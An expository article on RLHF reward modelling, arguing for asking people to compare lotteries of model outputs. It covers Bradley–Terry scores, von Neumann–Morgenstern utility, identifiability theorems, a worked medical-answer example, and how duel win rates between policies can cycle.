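# Eliciting human preferences over lotteries of model outputs

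## What single-output comparisons leave unknown

Eliciting human preferences over lotteries of model outputs is a proposed way of finding out what people want from an AI language model. In economics, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, of which one will occur. Asking a chatbot a question is a lottery because the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Developers currently ask people mostly to compare two definite answers. Under the proposal, they would ask people to compare lotteries, such as an assistant that always gives a passable answer and one that usually gives an excellent answer but sometimes a dangerous one.

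In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adapting language models to people's wishes, developers turn choices between single outputs into a numerical reward and then look for the policy with the highest average reward. A policy is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over outputs, and a language model is one. Choices between single outputs show which output a person likes better, but not how large a chance of a bad output the person would accept in exchange for a better chance of a good one. The ranking of policies can depend on that tradeoff, which is the argument for asking people about lotteries.

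### From pairwise choices to an average reward

RLHF begins with a prompt and two responses to it, from which an annotator picks the better. Developers then train a reward model to predict such choices. It is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, the score. The formula that connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x, the probability that the annotator chooses y₁ over y₂ is

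P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

One output's lead in score over another is the log-odds that a person chooses it over the other. A lead of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Maximum likelihood fitting gives each comparison a training loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Lambert derives this loss from the formula above in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points and about 3.05 when it trails by 3 points, so training adjusts the model most on pairs it currently ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the formula, that choices depend only on differences in reward and that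 preferences are transitive, and notes that real preferences violate both.

Once the reward model is ready, developers train the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The average runs over prompts and over the outputs that the policy produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the model before this stage, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. RLHF inherited the averaging from reinforcement learning, which usually aims to maximize expected return. An average treats an 80% chance of a score of 4, with a 20% chance of 0, as exactly equal to a certain score of 3.2, but annotators who compared two definite responses never had to choose between options like these.

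### Expected utility

If numbers record only the order of outcomes, their averages can't be used to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two 50-50 gambles. The first has outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the second has outcomes numbered 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now has the higher average. Economists call a scale ordinal if it records only order, and cardinal if the sizes of its gaps also carry meaning.

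John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) showed in the 1940s how preferences over lotteries can supply a cardinal scale. Their theorem puts four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if M is at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
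- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

For a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes whose probability-weighted average ranks every lottery as the person does. This function is the person's vNM utility. It is unique except for its zero point and unit, so any other function that represents the preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a positive. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and units but agree on which of two temperature differences is larger.

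Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved the corresponding result for language models. They treat a model as a map from prompts to lotteries over responses and consider one party's preferences over whole models, preferring to read that party as the developer. The preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is some reward r(x, y) for which the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y), over all prompts and responses, ranks the models as that party does. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. A developer who accepts the axioms can therefore soundly average a reward if it is this r, but using Bradley–Terry scores in its place needs to be justified.

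Some researchers doubt the axioms. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* describes the vNM theorem as what justifies, in theory, building a numerical reward at all. His *Lecture 8* argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for annotators, because their preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular when the material is complex. Many people also violate the independence axiom, without seeming irrational, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. These are serious objections to inferring utilities directly from people's answers. But drift, framing and circular preferences also damage single-output comparisons, so they give no reason to think that averaging scores from those comparisons works any better.

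### A medical example

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is excellent because it explains the interaction and what to do about it. Answer B is adequate because it is correct but lacks detail. Answer C is harmful because it wrongly says the combination is safe. People choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and 3, so if we set C's Bradley–Terry score to 0, B's is about 3 and A's is about 4.

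One policy gives A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, and another always gives B. The first policy's average Bradley–Terry score is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the second's is 3, so a developer who maximises average reward prefers the first, which gives one user in five dangerous advice.

Another person might prefer B for certain to any gamble between A and C with less than a 99% chance of A, and be indifferent at 99%. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, this indifference means u(B) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. The risky policy then has an expected utility of 0.80 and the steady one 0.99, so the ranking is reversed.

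| Scale | A | B | C | A 80%, C 20% | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 | 3 |
| The same, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| vNM utility of the cautious person | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The bottom two rows differ only in the position of B. Plotted against the Bradley–Terry score, the cautious person's utility climbs steeply from C to B and is almost flat from B to A. This curvature determines which risks are worth taking. On the rescaled Bradley–Terry scale, a gamble between A and C beats a certain B if the chance of A is above 75%, whereas the cautious person's threshold is 99%. When the chance is between 75% and 99%, the two scales recommend different policies. Another person might have u(B) = 0.5 and accept any chance above 50%, even though all three scales rank A above B and B above C.

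Bradley–Terry scores give more than an order, because the gaps between them come from real choice frequencies. But those gaps measure how reliably people pick one output over another, which need not match how important the difference is. If 5% of annotators choose C over B because they miss the error, that figure reflects how visible the error is, while a patient may care far more about its consequences. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two imagined comparisons. In the first, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign the two improvements equal weight.

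Scores would match vNM utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit, if every choice came from utility plus random error of the right shape and a constant size. Developers can seldom check this assumption about error on a given pair, because preference datasets typically hold only one comparison per pair. Differences between annotators add another problem. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when choices depend on a context hidden from the learner, scores fitted to uniformly drawn pairs rank outputs by their average chance of winning a comparison rather than by expected utility.

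### When curvature matters

None of this matters when the policy can give the best output to every prompt and nothing penalises it for doing so, because the optimum is then to give that output every time. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) makes this point for the case without a KL constraint, where the optimal policy puts all its probability on the option with the highest estimated reward. Rescaling the rewards without changing their order leaves the same option highest, so a developer who could reliably get answer A would not need to know whether B is worth 0.75 or 0.99. Best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts N responses and the system returns the one with the top score, also depends only on the order of the scores.

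Curvature matters when the feasible policies force a trade between good outputs and bad ones. The most obvious reason for such a trade is uncertainty about outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a task in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action averages +0.5 and is the better choice; if a win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. Someone who compares the three outcomes without error will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both versions, so we cannot tell from these rankings which action is best. A chatbot faces the same kind of choice whenever it lacks a fact. A model that is unsure whether the two medicines interact can give a full answer, which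 will turn out to be A or C, or it can give the cautious B. Unless it learns the fact, no policy will yield A every time.

Limited capacity has a similar effect across prompts, since a change that improves some answers can worsen others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. The scale determines which of these trade-offs look worthwhile. Suppose the values of A, B and C don't vary by prompt. By Bradley–Terry score, raising an answer from B to A gains 1 point and raising one from C to B gains 3, so four B-to-A improvements outweigh one from C to B. For the cautious person, the gains are 0.01 and 0.99, so it takes 99 B-to-A improvements to match one from C to B.

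Nearly all RLHF includes a KL term, which penalises distance from the reference policy. This amounts to limiting the set of feasible policies, since *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) states that the optimum under a hard limit on KL is also an optimum under some penalty weight. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the penalised optimum as an idealised stand-in for RLHF. This optimum multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the penalty weight, and rescales the results to sum to one. The size of every reward gap therefore directly affects the policy. With β = 1, Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 3 and 0 multiply the odds of A against B by 2.7 and the odds of B against C by 20. The cautious person's utilities, stretched to the same range, are 4, 3.96 and 0, and the factors become 1.04 and 52. Training on these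 utilities would do little to turn adequate answers into excellent ones and would push much harder against harmful ones. A developer can adjust β to compensate for multiplying all the rewards by a constant, but not for changing the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers a more extreme case, in which one response beats an already good reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference between the two, yet with the KL weight at 1, training on raw Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the odds of the slightly better response relative to the other by about 10. Wang and colleagues conclude that such rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities". They replace each score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score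 of a good enough response. The new score rises roughly linearly with r below r_ref and flattens quickly above it. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than raw scores, though the judges were other models. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) adapts an existing utility function from economics for the same purpose and also reports gains, on models with 2 billion parameters.

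These experiments are good evidence that the shape of the reward scale affects the trained model. They are much weaker evidence about the shape of people's own preferences, since the researchers derived the curve from a goal they had set or borrowed it from economic theory. In the medical example, the value of answer B depends on the designer's choice of reference response. Under the transformation of Wang and colleagues, rescaled so that A is 1 and C is 0, B is worth 0.81 if the reference is as good as A, 0.86 if it is as good as B, and 0.95 if it is no better than C. All three values happen to reverse the Bradley–Terry ranking of the two policies. But they give different rankings when the chance of A is 90%, and single-output comparisons can't show which value is right.

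### Asking about the distributions

The proposal is to ask people directly whether they would rather have an assistant that always gives B or one that gives A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. The options may be explicit gambles, sets of sampled outputs or whole policies. In each case the person judges the kind of object that training has to rank, and the answers provide evidence about the curvature of the utility function without assuming that choice frequencies measure importance. Theorists have long used preferences over lotteries to construct cardinal scales, and Knox and colleagues note that such preferences are needed when outcomes are uncertain. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) develops a method for estimating a utility function from noisy choices between pairs of lotteries.

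For language models, however, the idea remains almost entirely a proposal. Whitfill and Slocum list inferring cardinal ratings from lottery choices as future work, and Lambert observes that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings of single completions. Even one reliable answer to a lottery question would add information that those rankings lack. A person who chooses B for sure over the 80% gamble has a u(B) above 0.80, which rules out the 0.75 that the Bradley–Terry scores imply. If they also choose B over a gamble with a 95% chance of A, u(B) must be above 0.95.

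## What each kind of comparison can determine in principle

Before paying for lottery questions, a developer needs to know what cheaper questions could reveal. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited answers of a given kind would determine it, perhaps up to harmless changes such as a new zero point. If two different rewards would produce the same answers, collecting more of those answers can't tell them apart, and the developer has to ask a different kind of question.

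### Order, errors and lotteries

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what several kinds of data can identify. In its setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward at each step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted, and people compare trajectories by their returns. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the prompt is the starting state, the response is the whole trajectory, and the return is the response's reward.

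The table gives their results for comparisons. "Logistic" errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one trajectory over another equal the difference in their returns times a known constant.

| What people compare | Errors in their answers | Changes to the reward that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of trajectories | Logistic | None |
| Complete trajectories | Logistic | Adding one constant to every return |
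| Pieces of trajectories | None | Multiplying by a positive constant; in some environments, also other changes that preserve order and keep zero at zero |
| Complete trajectories | None | At least adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one, and possibly many others |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories | None | Adding a constant to every return and multiplying by a positive one |

The table leaves out rewards for steps the agent can never reach. For complete trajectories, it also leaves out changes that move reward from one step to another without affecting any trajectory's total.

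People who make no errors always choose the trajectory with the higher return, whether it leads by 0.1 or by 100, so their choices reveal only the order of the returns. For a chatbot with a fixed list of possible responses, any rewards that put the responses in the same order would fit those choices equally well. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the data sources they study are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because knowing the order of the returns is not enough to find an optimal policy when chance affects the outcome.

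People's errors can reveal how much better one trajectory is than another. If people choose one trajectory over another 73% of the time, and we know that their errors are logistic, we can infer that it leads by 1 point. But we need the exact choice probability, which requires many answers to the same question, and the right error curve. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a difference.

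The result for lotteries applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with return as the utility. It assumes that people's preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, but it needs no assumption about how the chance of an error varies between comparisons. Lottery comparisons leave the unit of return undetermined. Logistic comparisons do determine it, but only because the logistic model assumes that the size of the errors is known. Changing the unit doesn't affect which policy has the highest average return.

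Knox and colleagues used their example of a safe action and a risky one to prove that the order of outcomes is not enough to determine the best action. Error-free annotators give the same answers whether a win is worth 11 or 9, so no number of answers can distinguish the two rewards. But the risky action is best if a win is worth 11, and the safe action is best if it is worth 9.

If annotators' errors follow a logistic curve, their error rates could in theory distinguish the two rewards. With a factor of 1, an annotator would wrongly choose safety over the win about 17 times in a million if the win were worth 11, and about 123 times in a million if it were worth 9. To see the difference, a developer would have to ask about the same pair tens of thousands of times and assume the logistic curve holds even for such rare mistakes. Asking people to choose between the safe action and the risky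 one, given the odds, could distinguish the rewards with far fewer answers.

### One prompt against another

In Skalse and colleagues' results for complete trajectories, a single constant covers all starting states because people may compare trajectories that start in different places. Chatbot annotators almost always compare two responses to the same prompt. Such comparisons, however carefully made, can't determine how the value of a response to one prompt compares with the value of a response to another.

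Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only labels of which response to a prompt is better can always select the model that a developer most prefers, however large the dataset. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. One model gives the better answer about medicines, and the other writes the better birthday poem. Two developers could agree on which response is better for each prompt, while one cares more about the medicines and the other more about the poem. They would label every pair of responses identically, so any training algorithm would receive the same dataset from both and select the same model, which would be the wrong one for one of them.

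The same proof also shows that lottery questions cannot distinguish the two developers if each question stays within one prompt. Whitfill and Slocum define a developer's preferences over distributions of responses to a prompt by taking a model and changing only how it answers that prompt. The two developers share all of these preferences, so they would agree on every such question.

A second theorem gives the exact freedom that remains when a developer's preferences over whole models are known. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences if and only if

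r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The shift b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. Every model's response probabilities for a prompt sum to 1, so the shift adds the same amount to every model's total. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry fits do not determine the shift either. But the multiplier a must be the same for all prompts. Doubling the reward on the medical prompt alone would double its importance relative to the poem prompt, which could reverse the choice between the two models.

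The proof uses mixtures of models. If a developer mixes two models half and half, the mixture's total reward is halfway between the two models' totals, under both r₁ and r₂. Any function that converts totals under one reward into totals under the other must therefore preserve halfway points. The same holds for mixtures in other proportions, so the function must be a straight line. Holding all prompts but one fixed then shows that r₁ and a · r₂ can differ only by a constant on that prompt.

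These theorems have a direct consequence for the design of questions. Suppose that lottery questions within each prompt have given us a utility uₓ(y), running from 0 for the worst anchor to 1 for the best. Every reward that fits the answers has the form

r(x, y) = aₓ · uₓ(y) + b(x),

where each prompt has its own positive multiplier aₓ. The questions have fixed the curvature for each prompt but left its unit free. We know that an adequate medical answer is worth 0.99 of the way from harmful to excellent, say, but not how that whole range compares with the range from a poor poem to a good one.

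Only a comparison that spans prompts can show this. Suppose one model always gives the excellent medical answer but writes the poor poem. Another writes the good poem, but gives the excellent medical answer with probability q and the harmful one otherwise. If the developer is indifferent between them, the gain on the poem must equal the expected loss on the medical prompt:

a(poem) = (1 − q) · a(medical).

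Indifference at q = 0.999 means the poem's whole range is worth a thousandth of the medical answer's. Each such indifference links two prompts, so a chain of n − 1 would link n prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's formula simply adds up prompts, so aₓ also reflects how often each prompt comes up. A developer whose training data already contain prompts at their natural frequency should ask about one occurrence of each, or frequency will count twice.

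The need for such links doesn't disappear when a model has more than two options. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat training as a choice among strategies that the model already has, under the condition that it can't match every prompt to the strategy that suits it best. They give an example with three strategies and three prompts, in which the model has to use one strategy throughout. Here is a version with simple numbers:

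| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in prompts 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Specialist in prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The compromise has the highest total but is not the best answer to any prompt. A Borda count, which gives two points for first place and one for second, gives 3 points to the compromise and 4 to the specialist in prompts 1 and 2. Earlier work found that standard RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count in this situation, so RLHF would pick the specialist. Zhao and colleagues proved more generally that, for every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns from order alone, some set of utilities makes the result fall short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free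 comparisons collected during training. However, it is a worst-case result and does not establish how often real preferences look like this.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

Someone's decisions can reveal such a tradeoff even when nobody asks about it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a person who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is correct. The running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

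The doctor can make two mistakes, treating a patient who doesn't need it or failing to treat one who does. Only the relative cost of these mistakes affects the decision, so we can set the cost of needless treatment at c and the cost of a missed heart attack at 1 − c. Suppose the test results imply a probability q of a heart attack. Then the expected costs are:

- (1 − q) · c if the doctor treats the patient
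- q · (1 − c) if the doctor does not.

Treatment is at least as good when (1 − q) · c ≤ q · (1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c. The best threshold for treatment is therefore c, which represents the doctor's tradeoff between the two errors. A doctor who treats patients with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack, and no others, has c = 0.1 and regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as needless treatment.

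If every case were clear, q would always be 0 or 1, and doctors with very different values of c would make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can then estimate c reliably, even from unlimited decisions. With uncertain cases, an observer can look for the point at which the doctor starts to treat. To estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

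log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If the probabilities of a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and about 370 decisions locate the threshold to within 0.01 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes about 3,700. Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

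Choices between definite outputs resemble the clear cases. Almost everyone prefers an adequate medical answer to a harmful one, whatever risks they would accept. A choice between the adequate answer for certain and a gamble on the excellent one has the same structure as the doctor's decision. The person should accept the gamble when its chance of success exceeds the utility of the adequate answer. The term p_c also implies that gambles far from the threshold are nearly useless. Someone whose threshold is 99% will reject gambles at 50%, 70% and 90%. Unlike an observer, an interviewer can choose the gambles. If people answered without error, six questions that each halved the remaining range would locate the threshold to within 0.01.

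These are theorems about an idealised decision maker, not findings about doctors. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the person minimises expected loss and that the observer knows the true probabilities. They allow for some mistakes, such as a doctor ignoring part of the evidence. If the observer doesn't know which part, the number of decisions their guarantee requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. They leave to future work the possibility that people don't follow expected utility at all.

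### The case for Bradley–Terry scores

If people's errors are logistic, unlimited comparisons of single outputs would determine the optimal policy without lottery questions, even when outcomes are uncertain. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the argument for this. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, and these differences determine every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy has the highest average return. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that the usual training loss pushes a reward model towards the true choice probabilities, and so towards the preference strengths behind them, although this may fail when each pair has only one label.

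Lang and colleagues describe the assumption about errors as false in practice, but the argument doesn't need errors to be exactly logistic. Suppose they follow a normal curve instead, and that output D leads output E by 1 point, and E leads F by 1 point. People would then choose D over E 84% of the time, E over F 84% of the time, and D over F 97.7% of the time. A developer who assumes logistic errors would convert these figures into leads of 1.7, 1.7 and 3.8. Since 1.7 + 1.7 is only 3.4, the developer can tell that the assumed curve is wrong, whereas the leads do add up under the normal curve.

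*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses this requirement to avoid assuming a known curve. The paper assumes that choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, through one unknown curve that is the same for all prompts. If the outputs are varied enough, the data then determine the reward up to a common multiplier and a separate shift for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum allow the same freedom. This result also answers one objection from Zhao and colleagues, that a developer would have to know beforehand how errors relate to the strength of a preference.

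The link between prompts now depends on the single curve, which assumes that a given difference in value produces the same error rate on every prompt. Under this assumption, if people choose the better of two poems as often as the better of two medical answers, the two improvements must be equally valuable. This is hard to believe in Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of a spelling error with dangerous health advice.

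Even a single curve that fits perfectly would leave a gap in the argument, as another example from Zhao and colleagues shows. Suppose people choose between outputs in proportion to their utilities, so that an output worth u beats one worth v with probability u / (u + v). An output worth 0.8 then beats one worth 0.4 two-thirds of the time. An output worth 0.2 beats one worth 0.1 just as often, although the difference in utility is only a quarter as large.

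The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices exactly, with the logarithm of utility as the score. But average log utility can rank lotteries differently from average utility. An even gamble between utilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.5, which is better than a guaranteed 0.45. But the gamble's average score is the same as that of a guaranteed 0.4, so a developer who relied on the scores would choose the guaranteed 0.45. Zhao and colleagues proved that, when choices are made this way, learning from comparisons can fall short of the best model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

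No test on single-output choices could have exposed the mistake, because the scores predict all of those choices correctly. Such choices can identify a scale on which people's errors are uniform. Whether the same scale also describes the risks people would take is a separate question, and the most direct way to answer it is to offer them choices that involve risk.

### What the fit recovers when its assumptions fail

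Developers fit Bradley–Terry scores even when no set of scores could reproduce the choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines what this produces when annotators notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format, plus the product of the true difference in value and the attention the pair receives. A nearly even split can therefore mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. A Bradley–Terry fit treats both cases as a small difference in value.

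If every pair gets the same attention and there are no defaults, the scores are a multiple of the true values. When attention varies between pairs, the scores can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose answers D, E and F have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People choose D over E 60% of the time and E over F 88% of the time, but D over F only 60% of the time, because F's faults are hard to see beside D. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But no set of scores can reproduce these percentages, since D's lead over F would have to equal its lead over E plus E's lead over F. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives D about 0.98, E about 1.11 and F 0, which puts E above D even though D is better and most people prefer it.

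How often the developer shows each pair can change this order. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit minimises the average mismatch between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. If half of the comparisons were between D and E, and each of the other two pairs made up a quarter, the fit to the same annotators' choices would rank D first. Because the scale depends on the mix of questions, it is a poor basis for deciding which risks to take.

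Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a good fit. If winners and losers come independently from two separate sources for each prompt, some set of scores will reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. A developer can arrange this by taking all the winners from a good generator and all the losers from a bad one. But each response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good generator's probability of producing it to the bad generator's, so the scores fit the data but describe the two generators instead of the strength of anyone's preferences.

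Human votes deviate slightly from what Bradley–Terry scores can represent. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and kept 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. Cyclic variation, which no set of scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). The resulting loss of information was only about 0.003 bits per vote, partly due to noise. Xing is cautious about the cause, since combining votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles. These votes give little reason to reject Bradley–Terry scores as a summary of who wins, but they don't show which gambles the voters would accept.

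Scores can fail to measure value even when there are no cycles. If annotators consistently favour concise answers, that bias changes each answer's score by an amount that stays the same across comparisons, so it creates no cycle. More generally, Xing proved that, without limits on attention and defaults, any reward can explain any set of choice probabilities. Neither more votes of the same kind nor a larger reward model would solve this problem.

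Lottery questions would not correct for inattention either. Annotators who overlook the error in a harmful medical answer will accept too many gambles that include that answer, so the utility inferred for the adequate answer will be too low. Lottery questions can help determine curvature and the relative importance of prompts only if annotators understand the outcomes they are gambling on.

Developers might not need many such questions. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of cardinal answers can keep the shortfall from the best choice within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that people could flag especially poor responses or state how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lottery questions can also elicit cardinal answers, so a developer could use single-output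 comparisons to establish the order and a much smaller set of lottery questions to determine the curvature and link the prompts.

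## Comparing trajectories and whole policies

Since the aim is to rank policies, the obvious lotteries to have people choose between are two policies. Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains agents on people's choices instead of a reward written in advance, have come closest to asking people to compare policies. But most show people single trajectories and draw conclusions about policies from their choices, and those conclusions can be wrong.

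### From single runs to policies

In a typical experiment, an agent makes two runs and a person picks the better one. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) lists successes in Atari games, simulated robots, autonomous driving and the tuning of robot controllers. It sorts the methods into three groups: those that search directly for a better policy, those that learn which action people prefer in each state, and those that learn a utility for trajectories. The paper's own method is in the last group and, like RLHF, looks for the policy with the highest average utility.

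Later theorists have mostly studied how much data such methods need. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive a single score for a whole trajectory, as when people judge a language model's complete output instead of each word. They prove that choices between two trajectories can be as statistically efficient as numerical scores, provided the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also show that in some environments learning from feedback on whole trajectories takes exponentially more data than learning from a reward at every step. They take the link between choices and utilities as given, so their results don't help a developer who doubts it.

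### Two meanings of "better"

Suppose a steady policy always produces a trajectory with a vNM utility of 3 for some person, while a risky policy produces one with a utility of 4 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If we draw one run from each policy and ask the person which is better, they will pick the risky policy's run 60% of the time. But the risky policy's expected utility is only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the person would rather have the steady policy. "People prefer the risky policy" is therefore true only in the sense that its runs usually beat the steady policy's, since people would not choose its distribution of outcomes.

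Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the first meaning as a popular decision model. It ranks policy π at least as high as policy π′ when

P(h ≿ h′) ≥ P(h′ ≿ h),

where h is a random run of π, h′ is a random run of π′, and ≿ means "at least as good as". The attraction is that the rule needs only a ranking of runs and no numerical reward. For the same reason, it takes no account of how much better one run is than another. Lowering the risky policy's bad outcome from 0 to −1,000 would leave its winning probability at 60%. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give an example in the other direction. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the average reward but wins only 10% of duels.

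Win rates between chatbots also count how often one chatbot's answer is preferred to the other's. In the medical example, people choose the excellent answer over the adequate one 73% of the time, and the harmful answer over the adequate one 5% of the time. A policy that gives the excellent answer 80% of the time and the harmful one 20% of the time therefore beats a policy that always gives the adequate answer in 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 5% = 59% of votes. The cautious person from that example would still strongly prefer the policy that always gives the adequate answer.

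Annotators' errors can make the two meanings agree. Suppose people choose a run with probability 0.5 plus a tenth of its lead in value. They would pick the steady policy's 3 over a 4 with probability 0.4, and over a 0 with probability 0.8. The steady policy would therefore win 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56% of duels, which matches the ranking by average value. Xu and colleagues prove that the two meanings always agree when the probability of a choice is linear in the difference in return, because averaging the choice probabilities then amounts to averaging the returns. The meanings also agree when the environment involves no chance and people pick the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half.

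Logistic errors don't guarantee this. With the values above, the steady policy would win 54% of duels under the Bradley–Terry model. If every value were ten times as large, so that people almost never made mistakes, it would win only 40%. More careful annotators would make the vote a worse guide to average utility. Xu and colleagues handle this by basing their algorithms on the assumption that a policy's advantage in duels is at least proportional to its advantage in average return. A developer who wanted to use win rates this way would need evidence for that assumption.

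### Preference cycles

The duel rule can also fail to produce any ranking at all. A third policy is enough to show this:

| Policy | Outcomes | Average | Result of duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 3 | 3.0 | Beats the long shot 70% of the time |
| Risky | 4 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 2.4 | Beats the steady policy 60% of the time |
| Long shot | 5 with probability 0.3, otherwise 1 | 2.2 | Beats the risky policy 58% of the time |

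The long shot beats the risky policy 58% of the time: 40% when the risky policy produces 0, and another 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% when the long shot produces 5 and the risky policy produces 4. A developer who always switched to the policy that won a majority of duels against the current one would go from steady to risky, from risky to the long shot, and back to steady. Every annotator ranks the outcomes 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 in that order and makes no mistakes, so the cycle comes entirely from counting duels. Xu and colleagues prove that such cycles can arise in sequential tasks even when comparisons are free of error, and that there may then be no policy that beats all the others.

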